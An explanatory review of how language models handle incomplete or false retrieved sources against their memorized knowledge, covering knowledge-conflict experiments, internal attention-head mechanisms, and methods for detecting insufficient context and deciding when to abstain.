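# Incomplete retrieved sources and what a language model already knows

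## What is an incomplete source, and how does it differ from a false one?

A large language model produces text from patterns it learned in a very large body of writing. Training also stores facts in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Asked for the capital of Hungary, a model will answer "Budapest" without looking anything up. Researchers call what a model can state this way its parametric knowledge ("parameters" is another word for weights), or "memory" for short.

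Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, measured how far such memory goes. They trained models of Google's T5 family to answer questions without any text to consult, and compared the task to a closed-book exam. An answer that a model gives from the question alone is therefore called a closed-book answer. Their best model, with about 11 billion parameters, matched the reference answer on 35.2% of Natural Questions, a collection of real web queries. The best system in their comparison that could look things up reached 41.5%. In one miss typical of memory, T5 named James Brokenshire as the secretary of state for Northern Ireland, while the reference answer was his successor, Karen Bradley.

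The usual remedy is to give the model something to read. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design now called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A retriever compared each question with 21 million hundred-word passages from Wikipedia and selected the few that matched best. A language model then worked out an answer from the question and each passage separately, and the system combined the resulting probabilities. Later systems usually put all the passages into one prompt. In both designs, the passages are called the retrieved context. A model with retrieved context can still draw on its memory. When none of the passages contained the answer to a question from the Natural Questions dataset, the original system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time.

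A search agent is a model that decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop. These decisions create new ways for information to go missing. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which classifies the failures of agents on accounting work, lists several. An agent may rely on parametric knowledge and never search, retrieve only some of what the task needs, or leave the right search result unopened.

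### How text can relate to memory

Two stores of information can disagree. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey of the research, sort the disagreements into three classes:

- Text against memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, give the example of a model whose training text had Argentina as men's football world champions, and whose prompt now reports that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final.
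- Text against text, as when two search results give different dates for one event. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) divides this class into six types (misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity) and reports that models lean towards whichever evidence comes first.
- Memory against itself. A model gives different answers to similar questions, mainly because its training data contained conflicting information. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes a practical difference here: extra context offers some control over a clash between text and memory.

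All three classes involve a contradiction, but much retrieved text contradicts nothing. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a wider scheme of four relations along with the EchoQA test. The examples in the table come from that paper, and in each one the model already knows that the Earth is spherical.

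| Relation | Question | Retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | What shape is the Earth? | The Earth is spherical. |
| Complementary | What shape is the planet Z-man was born on? | Z-man was born on Earth. |
| Conflicting | What shape is the Earth? | The Earth is flat. |
| Irrelevant | What shape is the Earth? | The Earth orbits the Sun. |

Cheng and colleagues kept only facts that each model had already answered correctly, so in their scheme memory is always right when it conflicts with a text. Nobody can assume that outside a test. The report of Spain's victory, for example, is true but conflicts with an older model's memory. A true text can also seem to conflict with a true memory if the text gives a general rule and the model remembers an exception to it. A model therefore cannot decide which to follow just from how the text relates to its memory.

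### Five kinds of incompleteness

An incomplete source makes only true statements but omits something needed for the correct answer. Whether a source is incomplete depends on the question. A page that gives a building's height is complete if the question is how tall the building is.

Whether a source is incomplete also depends on how much of it reaches the model. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, ran the query "When did Toyota first come?" through Google and got snippets with 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the start of particular divisions and the release of the first cars. The snippets could conflict without any article being wrong, because they had lost the words that tied each date to its event. Cattan and colleagues replaced the snippets with longer extracts from the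 pages.

The simplest kind of incomplete source leaves out the answer. For example, someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the retrieved page gives only its height, ticket prices and queue length. A source can also cover only part of a question. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) describes a student who asks an admissions assistant about an overseas degree, an English test score and a grade average. The assistant's reference material covers only the degree and the test.

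A source can also supply one step of a chain. A traveller asks which currency to bring to a conference, and the invitation gives only the city, Tallinn. The traveller still needs to know which country Tallinn is in and what people pay with there. The danger is a shortcut across the gap. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, point out that a text which places the birth of Bob's mother in New York does not show that Bob was born there too. Missing steps are common among wrong answers. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), a question-answering method gave 2,758 answers that failed to match the reference, and for 1,248 of these it had not read every paragraph that the question required. Usually the gap was small: 1,047 of the 1,248 lacked exactly one paragraph. (Some of the 2,758 may have been correct answers in different words, since the scoring demanded an exact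 match.)

A source can also be incomplete because it states a rule without its exception. For example, a library leaflet may tell readers that they can renew loans online but omit that they cannot renew a book another reader has reserved. When the omission is deliberate, the statement is a half-truth. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a statement that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for an online census, which omitted that the government would provide them. But a source can be incomplete without any intent to mislead, as when the leaflet's author may have run out of room.

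This kind of incomplete source is close to false, and a single word can make it false. For example, "readers can renew loans" is true as a general rule, but "readers can renew every loan" is false. Mohammadi found that models sometimes introduce this error themselves. Their material stated that most programmes require a score of 6.5, but the model dropped "most" and gave the requirement as 6.5.

A source may give only part of a list. If someone looks up which pharmacies open on Sundays and sees the first ten results, the pharmacy on their street may be open even if it isn't among them.

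Finally, a source may be out of date. For example, a spring timetable may put the last bus at 23:10 when the summer timetable has since moved it to 22:40. Only some facts are open to this problem. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, separates static facts, which have one version, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on the viewpoint. If an outdated page carries its date, every sentence on it can still be correct for that date, even though the page lacks later news. Undated pages are harder to interpret because the reader can't tell what date a word like "currently" refers to. When Cattan and colleagues asked how many countries had recognised same-sex marriage, they got 37, 38 and 35 from different results, one of which used that word.

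### No wrong sentence to find

A false source contains at least one wrong sentence, which someone with a better source can find. One of the search results in Cattan and colleagues' collection gives May 30, 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*. Another gives April 4 as the premiere and May 30 as the date of the last episode, so a reader who compares the two can find the error.

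Such a comparison doesn't work on the library leaflet, because each of its sentences would pass. The reader makes the mistake by assuming, though the leaflet doesn't say so, that it contains everything relevant about renewals. That assumption is about the leaflet as a whole, so checking its sentences one at a time won't reveal the mistake.

The test in *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) isolates this. One example asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had the phrase "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. In one version the list is the official index for the whole conference, and the right answer is no. In another it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, and in a third it is the complete index of the main track, which leaves out the other tracks. In both of these, the right answer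 is that the list isn't enough to tell. The titles are identical in all three versions, so a fact-checker would reach the same verdict on them each time, even though the correct answer to the question changes.

Truth and sufficiency are therefore separate questions. As Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) also argue in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, evidence may be too thin to settle a claim whether or not the claim is true. A false source can also be sufficient. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if a plausible, definitive answer follows from it, and a page with the wrong birthplace meets that standard because it gives a definitive answer, even though the answer is wrong.

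Tools for detecting false statements do not easily detect omissions. Li, Jian and Su (2026), in *Latent Causal Void*, observe that automatic misinformation detectors do well when the deception is visible in what an article explicitly states. To detect omissions, they had to add a stage in which a language model compares the article with others from the same period and writes out the missing fact.

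A model can learn to detect missing evidence without learning to recognise evidence that is present but insufficient. Qiu and colleagues trained a small fact-verification model on data in which "not enough information" always came with an empty placeholder. The model learned to recognise the placeholders perfectly. They then tested it on 54 cases in which human annotators had confirmed that the evidence was on topic but insufficient. It recognised none of them, and instead assigned high probabilities to "supported" or "refuted". The failure was partly due to bad training data, since a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, handled such cases well at first and collapsed only after the same placeholder training.

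Retrieval often returns partial evidence. For *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected claims from fact-checking sites, searched the web for evidence on them and had people label the results. Half of the retrieved passages took no clear position or did not contain enough to address the claim, whereas the evidence was always sufficient in the two artificial datasets used for comparison. Outright falsehood seems rarer. Among Cattan and colleagues' 458 queries, annotators found 5 with conflicts due to misinformation and 62 with conflicts due to outdated information. Neither study gives natural rates, since one used only fact-checked claims and the other chose queries that were likely to produce conflicts, some of them because their answers change quickly. But the difference between the rates of partial and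 false evidence is large, and most earlier misinformation research had to create its false texts by altering true ones.

### What a good answer does

Cattan and colleagues would have the model disregard a false source and rely on accurate ones. Disregarding an incomplete source would throw away good information, including, in the case of the conference in Tallinn, the one fact the model could not have known. Following an incomplete source to the letter is no better, since it leads the library reader to count on a renewal that the library will refuse.

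Ideally, according to Joren and colleagues, the model answers correctly if the text and its parametric knowledge are enough between them, and otherwise abstains or asks for more information. The right response therefore depends on what is missing. The page about the Eiffel Tower has no opening date, but nearly any model can supply 1889 from memory. To answer the Tallinn question, the model has to take the city from the invitation and recall that the currency there is the euro. A model that knows how libraries usually work should correct what the library leaflet implies and answer that a book can be renewed unless someone has reserved it. The model is unlikely to have memorized one pharmacy's Sunday hours or this summer's bus times, so it should search again for those. If it cannot search, it can give the bus time along with the date of the timetable, but it should say that it does not know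 the pharmacy's hours.

A model should therefore abstain only as a last resort, not whenever evidence is missing. *EviBench* (2026), a test of product questions in which some sources are missing, labels cases where the remaining evidence still answers the question separately from cases where it is insufficient. It treats conflicting evidence as a further condition, which can occur whether or not evidence is missing.

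Mohammadi and Joren and colleagues disagree about the use of memory, though. Joren and colleagues' ideal treats a correct answer from memory as a success. Mohammadi counts any claim about an uncovered part of the question as an error, as well as any claim added to a covered part, even if it is true. The reason is that in immigration or admissions advice, a figure from memory may be out of date or wrong for the person asking, and the reader cannot tell which sentences came from the source.

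The two standards suit different deployments, and models can switch between them on request. In Mohammadi's 30-case pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and point out any gaps lowered the rates to 0% and 6%. Under that instruction, the admissions assistant should answer the student's questions about the degree and the English test, and say that its material does not cover the grade average.

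## What have experiments with false sources shown about how models choose?

Most of what researchers know about how models weigh text against memory comes from experiments with false text. Researchers typically find a question that a model can answer from memory, show the model a passage with a different answer, and ask again. If the model switches to the passage's answer, the switch is called an override. The first large studies reached opposite conclusions about how common overrides are, largely because the researchers wrote their passages differently.

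### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name, date or number. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. A model given this passage still answered "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

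The models were versions of T5 that the researchers had trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. The test used only questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. A model trained on Natural Questions went back to its original answer up to 20% of the time, and a model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, up to 75%. Many of the other answers matched neither the original nor the substitute. To compare models, Longpre and colleagues left those out and calculated a memorization ratio, which later studies adopted:

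memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers)

The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set but only 1.5% on test questions whose answers had not appeared there, so the models were mostly repeating answers they had learned in training. On training-set questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It also rose when the training passages were less relevant, which makes sense, since unhelpful passages do less to train a model to rely on what it retrieves. The effect shrank when models received many passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that 2–15% memorization remained when every retrieved passage contained the substitute answer.

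Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swaps were too crude. If a passage is changed to call London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument, that detail points to the original answer. The researchers therefore asked each of eight models to answer questions without sources and give some supporting background, then had ChatGPT write fluent passages from scratch supporting different answers. They dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since its memory was evidently not firm.

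The models often kept their own answers when names were swapped, as in the earlier study, but mostly gave them up when the false passages were fluent. When the models read two fluent false passages and none that supported their own answers, the memorization ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, was 3.7% for ChatGPT and ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% across the eight models.

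Some of these passages were true, though, because the new passage supported the correct answer whenever a model's closed-book answer was wrong. Before the researchers filtered the PopQA questions, ChatGPT had answered 44.4% of them wrongly and 44.6% correctly, so following the passage was often right.

The models followed contrary passages much less once another passage agreed with their memory. With one passage on each side, the memorization ratio was 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. Even when two passages contradicted its memory and only one agreed, GPT-4 kept its own answer about half the time. The order of the passages also mattered. PaLM2's ratio was 38.6% when the passage that agreed with memory came first and 72.2% when it came second.

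The effect of fluent text has held up on newer models. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models and found that every one was more likely to give the text's answer when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) replaced a one-sentence false claim. The median increase was 19 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 57.

### How wrong the text is, and how sure the model is

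If a test contains only false text, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring everything it reads. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, therefore tested models with both correct and false documents. They assembled over 1,200 questions in six domains (drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and locations), each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the documents to varying degrees. They changed doses and other quantities to between a tenth of the true value and ten times it, and shifted years by up to a century. For names, a slight change turned Bob Green into Rob Greene, and a comical one turned him into Blob Lawnface.

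Six models answered each question with and without a document. The table covers the cases in which only one source was right. The percentages for each case do not add up to 100 because some answers matched neither source.

| Model | Only memory right: chose memory | Only memory right: chose text | Only text right: chose memory | Only text right: chose text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 4.2% | 90.1% |
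| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 7.4% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 5.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 4.1% | 79.3% |

The models often replaced a correct answer from memory with a false one from the document, but they rarely kept a wrong answer when the document was correct. Claude Opus and GPT-4o used correct documents equally well, yet Opus adopted false answers about half as often, so a model can avoid one error without making more of the other. These rates do not describe everyday use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately included far more errors than a normal search would return. Correct documents raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 46.7% to 94.1%.

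Models followed altered documents less often when the alteration was larger. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the original document gave as 30 mg. Without the document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It switched to 30 when shown the original and to 45 when shown a version altered to say 45. When the altered document said 3, 12 or 300, GPT-4o kept its answer of 20. The model seems to have learned a rough range of plausible doses, which protected it from the most extreme errors but not from the more moderate 45.

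Models were also slightly less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the tokens in the answer it gave without the document. For each 10-point rise in that average, the model followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the domain.

Adding more documents made the models less likely to follow the altered one. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, the share of cases in which GPT-4o adopted the false answer, when only its memory was right, fell from 58.2% to 38.3%. But the added documents also made Claude Opus less likely to use the correct document when its memory was wrong, with the rate falling from 90.1% to 77.8%.

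### Five newer models and the wording of the task

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they put models in different situations. In the first, the model sees a single document and nothing else draws attention to its memory. In the second, the conversation contains both the model's own answer and a document that contradicts it. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

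The study tested these situations on five models with 450 PopQA questions, divided into three equal groups by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. The false document was always one sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the film's director was Gus Trikonis). The table's first column shows how often each model adopted the false answer when the sentence came before the question. For the second column, the prompt also mentioned the model's earlier answer. For the third, that answer appeared in the conversation as the model's previous reply. The last column comes from a separate run with 100 questions, in which the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge.

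| Model | Sentence alone | Reminded of its answer | After its own reply | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

Four of the five models adopted nearly every false answer when they saw the sentence alone. Claude adopted 99.1% of them, failing to do so on only 4 of the 450 questions. Without the sentence, it had answered 234 of the questions (52%) correctly. Since at most 4 of those 234 could be questions on which it didn't adopt the false answer, it gave up a correct answer at least 98% of the time.

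After the models had committed to an answer, facts about popular subjects became harder to override in GPT-5.5 and Llama. GPT-5.5 switched its answer on 94.6% of the questions about the least-viewed subjects and 71.0% of those about the most-viewed. Llama's rate fell from 84.6% to 53.8%. Gemini's rate hardly changed, although the last column of its results shows that it could resist a false sentence when told to.

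Popularity may not be the best predictor of which facts a model will give up when a source contradicts them. Augenstein describes experiments in which facts that never change were easier to override than facts that change often, and in which changeability predicted the outcome better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect, using the number of edits to each subject's entry in the Wikidata database, and found none. But nearly all the PopQA facts are stable, such as who directed a film, so both results may be right.

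The instructions had the largest effect. In the 100-question run, all five models adopted the false answer essentially every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. When it told them to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost stopped adopting the false answer, while Llama and DeepSeek complied only in part. Older models could fail to follow such instructions. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a prompt telling GPT-2 XL to rely on memory reduced its use of memory from 59.2% to 12.5%.

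Small changes in phrasing can reverse a result. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false sentence about a country's capital. When a plain question followed, the model never gave the memorized capital. When the prompt instead continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, the model gave the memorized capital 95.0% of the time. The prompts were raw text for the model to continue, not chat messages, so the exact figures may not carry over to assistants. Still, the difference makes it hard to treat any single rate as a fixed property of a model.

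The three-regimes results call for caution because the study has a single author and its false sentences are artificial. A program picked the wrong answers at random from the right category, so one sentence named an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. A model given such a sentence and then a question may reasonably treat the exchange as a reading exercise.

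The comparisons also change more than one thing at a time. When the sentence came after the model's own reply, the prompt included a warning that a new source disagreed. There was no such warning when the sentence appeared alone, so Claude's drop from 99.1% to 85.1% may be partly due to the warning as well as the earlier commitment. Likewise, the instruction to the model to use its own knowledge came with a warning that the document might contain errors.

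### What happens inside the model

Some researchers have looked for where a model combines information from the text with what it learned in training. The models in these studies are transformers, which process a prompt in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. The model predicts the next word from the information that has reached the last position in the prompt.

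In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" and asked for the capital of Poland. They found that some attention heads favoured Warsaw and others favoured London. By changing the strength of a single head, they could make a model give the prompt's answer up to 88% of the time.

Jin and colleagues traced the route in more detail, mainly in GPT-2 XL. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add information to the words of the prompt. Information about the question then reaches the last position. In the later layers, some heads, which they call memory heads, use the country's name to bring in the memorized capital, while others, which they call context heads, copy the capital from the false sentence. They tested this account in cases where the model was answering from memory.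 Blocking the last position from drawing on the false capital made the memorized answer more likely, while blocking it from drawing on the country's name in the false sentence made that answer less likely.

Both the memorized answer and the one in the text seem to be present inside the model before it responds. When Jin and colleagues translated the output of single heads directly into words, memory heads and context heads tended to yield different capitals. Across eight models, switching off selected heads raised the average use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off others raised the use of the text from 50.3% to 88.8%. Switching off a head cannot add a fact to a model, so the memorized answer must have remained available even when the model gave the other one. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the same translation technique layer by layer and found a clear preference between the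 two answers only in the second half of the network.

These experiments also suggest why a passage that agrees with memory has such a strong effect. When a prompt contained one true and one false sentence about a capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. It copied the capital from the true sentence and no longer recalled it from the country's name.

However, some heads don't fit the division into memory heads and context heads. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off single heads in Gemma-2b, once with a one-sentence false claim and once with a coherent false passage. With the single sentence, removing one head made the text's answer 13 percentage points more likely, so the head had been lowering that answer's probability. With the full passage, removing the same head made the text's answer 17 points less likely. Two of the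 four most influential heads reversed in this way.

Li and colleagues suggest that an attention head does not consistently favor either the memorized answer or the passage. Its output depends on its input from earlier layers, and a long passage changes that input. This also makes the heads hard to control in combination. With the coherent passage, the memorized answer had a probability of 3%. Switching off the most helpful head raised this to 12%, and switching off the top three raised it to 24%, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 14%.

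These experiments all used open models, most of them small by current standards, and tested simple facts such as capital cities. Jin and colleagues chose such facts to keep reasoning out of the experiment, and left cases where a model must reason with both text and memory for later work.

### Text that contradicts nothing

In nearly all of these experiments, the text contains a rival answer, and the researchers count how often the model picks it. A page about the Eiffel Tower that omits the opening date contains no rival answer, so the memorization ratio is not useful there. With no substituted answers to count, the ratio is 100% whether the model recalls 1889 every time or recalls it once in a hundred attempts and otherwise says it does not know. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out a related problem, which is that the ratio is not very informative when the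 model may not have known the original answer.

Many incomplete sources also require the model to combine the text with its memory rather than choose between them, as in the Tallinn example. Xie and colleagues came closest to testing this when they split the evidence for multi-step questions into separate facts. ChatGPT then abandoned its original answer in 38.2% of cases and adopted the one in an opposing passage that had not been split. This suggests that it had difficulty combining the facts. However, all the facts were in the prompt, rather than partly in the model's memory, and the opposing passage offered a complete alternative.

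Incomplete sources also lack the warning signs that helped models resist false ones. A model that has learned roughly what doses are normal can detect one that is ten times too high, but nothing in the library leaflet looks wrong. The results on confidence may apply better to incomplete sources. A model that is confident of the rule about reserved books is presumably more likely to mention it, but none of these experiments tested that.

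These experiments also don't show how often sources conflict with a model's memory in practice. Augenstein reports that such conflicts are rare in text that systems actually retrieve, and that artificial datasets exaggerate how often models reject the text they are given.

When the text gives a rival answer, a model's reply also doesn't show why it chose that answer. If Claude names David Nutter as the director, it may have weighed the sentence against its memory, or it may never have drawn on its memory. The second is possible because Cheng and colleagues found that models can fail to use what they know even when the text does not contradict it. Jeripity Venkata attributes that failure partly to feed-forward blocks that overwrite the text with stored facts, but that mechanism would make a model neglect the text, not its memory. To tell the two possibilities apart, an experiment has to remove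 the rival answer and test whether the model gives the one it knew.

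## How can a system tell that its sources are not enough?

A retriever returns the best matches in a collection of text even when none of them contains the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it does not hold the requested page. A retriever gives no such signal, so another part of the system has to detect that the answer is missing.

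Relevance is a poor guide to whether sources are enough. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A page explaining that mistyped addresses cause the error is highly relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

### A definition that needs no answer key

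The usual definition of "enough" comes from Joren and colleagues. A question Q and a context C have sufficient context if and only if there is an answer that "is a plausible answer to the question Q given the information in C". An answer is plausible if it could be an answer to such a question, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. They add that the answer must be definitive, and that a context can be insufficient because it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Otherwise, a page that only makes one city likely could count as sufficient.

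To answer a multi-step question, a reader may combine facts from the text but may not add links that the text lacks. A text that gives only the birthplace of Bob's mother is not enough to answer where Bob was born. It becomes enough if it also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. By the same rule, the Tallinn invitation is not enough to answer the question about currency.

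An ambiguous question has sufficient context if the text separates the possible meanings and answers the one intended. If someone asks what sport Mia plays, a text about a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball is enough. The text can also be ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" could mean Paris, France or Paris, Texas, but a further sentence about Ali's train from Paris to Marseille makes it clear that Ali lives in France.

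Many earlier checks tested entailment, which is whether the text supports a known answer. Joren and colleagues ask only whether the text supports some answer. Their test doesn't require the correct answer, so a system can apply it while working, and errors in a benchmark's answer key don't affect the result. However, text can pass the test even if it is false.

### An automatic rater

To test whether a model could apply the definition, Joren and colleagues had people label 115 question-text pairs. They made the set hard on purpose, and many of the insufficient texts mentioned the person or thing in the question. The best automatic rater was Gemini 1.5 Pro. They prompted it to list the questions a reader would have to settle, including any assumptions hidden in the original question, then answer them one at a time and give a verdict.

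Gemini agreed with the human labels on 93.0% of the pairs with one worked example in the prompt, and on 87.0% without it. Two methods that also received the correct answer did worse, with an entailment model scoring 82.6% and a simple search for the answer's wording scoring 80.9%. Gemini's 93.0% reflects eight errors in 115 pairs, so the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower.

Raters can err in either direction. On multi-step questions, the judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026), a system that searches repeatedly, rated 6.44% of insufficient cases as sufficient and 31.60% of sufficient cases as insufficient. Such a judge will cause unnecessary searches more often than premature answers.

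A rater is more useful if it also identifies what information is missing. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that does this. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions, and the first search finds nothing on allergies. The rater compares the retrieved passages and a draft answer with the request, reports what is missing, and prompts a new search for "rashes".

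### What models do with too little text

Joren and colleagues used their rater to sort the questions in three existing sets by whether they had sufficient context. Even in FreshQA, where people had picked supporting web pages, only 77.4% of the questions did. In MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, 44.6% did.

A comparison of 2024 models measured how often they abstained with and without retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without text and 52% with it. GPT-4o went from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, since a model given the answer should stop abstaining. Gemini's 100% is also unusual because it comes from FreshQA, where many answers change over time, so a model without text has good reason to decline. The published prompt for answering from text also called for an accurate answer and a closing line that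 began "The answer is:", without mentioning the option to decline.

Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. These rates are not directly comparable, because the first covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the retrieved text was insufficient, and these may be harder. On the hand-labelled set, models given insufficient text abstained in 50–73% of cases and gave wrong answers in 15–40%.

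A controlled experiment in *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) gives firmer evidence that partial text makes models less likely to abstain. It studied pages that are true but too general. For example, a model asked which disease lovastatin treats may find a page that mentions hyperlipidemia, when the correct answer is familial hyperlipidemia. The experiment gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. Some pages named only the family of diseases, and others mentioned neither the disease nor its family.

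Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 83.8% of the questions with uninformative pages and 55.3% of those with pages that named only the disease's family. Because the two groups contained different questions, Rayeed and colleagues also subtracted how often each model declined without any page. After this adjustment, the family-only pages lowered abstention by 13.8 points across the three models compared with the uninformative ones, and about half of the extra answers were wrong. When they kept the question the same and edited only the page, replacing the exact disease with its family lowered abstention by 17.4 points compared with deleting the sentence.

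Both kinds of page get the label "insufficient", but the coarse page narrows the answer to a short list, which a system could look up in a medical database.

Newer models also decide too early. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tested models on eligibility decisions with between one and four critical facts missing. GPT 5.2 did best of the unmodified models, but even with four facts missing it correctly deferred in only 70% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ruled the applicant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

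### Right answers from insufficient text

A system could refuse to answer whenever its rater finds the text insufficient, but it would then lose some correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that the strongest models in their study answered 35–62% of the insufficient cases correctly (8–23% on the hand-labelled set), and sorted these correct answers into eight types.

Some of the correct answers were luck. A guess at a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right, and a question about which of two bands has more members is not much harder to guess. When a question was ambiguous, the model sometimes picked the meaning that the answer key assumed.

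In other cases the model supplied what the text lacked. Sometimes it recalled the whole answer, and sometimes only one missing fact. For example, one question was about an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* and her role in the series *Married... with Children*, and the text listed the film's cast but not their roles in the series. The model also sometimes inferred a link, such as that the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

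The remaining types reflect the limits of the labels. Some questions took a lot of work, such as checking lists of cycling races against lists of each year's winners, and a model could succeed where the rater had given up on the text. In other cases, the rater or the grading program had made a mistake.

Joren and colleagues think that closed-book knowledge explains most of the correct answers that models give when the retrieved text is insufficient. But models still answered many such questions correctly after the researchers removed those that the models could answer without any text, so partial text evidently helps a model use what it knows.

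### Combining sufficiency with confidence

The researchers' alternative to blanket refusal uses a sufficiency label from FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper rater than Gemini, along with the model's confidence in its own answer. To measure this confidence in open models, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model repeatedly whether each was correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each.

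A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the two signals to estimate the risk that the answer is wrong. The system abstains when this risk exceeds a threshold that the operator sets. A medical service might choose a strict threshold and answer fewer questions. A model can still answer from insufficient text if it is confident enough.

On HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, using the sufficiency label along with confidence raised accuracy among the answered questions. The gain was more than 10 points for Gemma at the strictest thresholds, and more than 5 points for Gemini when it answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4% right overall, the label did not improve accuracy.

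FLAMe splits long text into chunks of 1,600 tokens and accepts the text if any single chunk is sufficient. It can therefore reject a sufficient text when the facts are split across chunks, as when one chunk names a film's director and another gives the director's birth year. *SURE-RAG* (2026) argues more generally that sufficiency is a property of the whole set of passages and can't be measured by scoring a single passage.

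Joren and colleagues also tried to train a small model, Mistral 7B, to abstain. They took 400 of the 2,000 training questions, all with insufficient context, and replaced their answers with "I don't know". On MuSiQue, however, the model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2% after training, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

### Enough for which reader?

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, instead measure sufficiency by how often a particular model answers correctly with the evidence. They show the model the same question with different selections of evidence, sample ten answers for each selection, and count how many are correct. By this measure, the Tallinn invitation would be enough for any model that has learned which currency Estonia uses.

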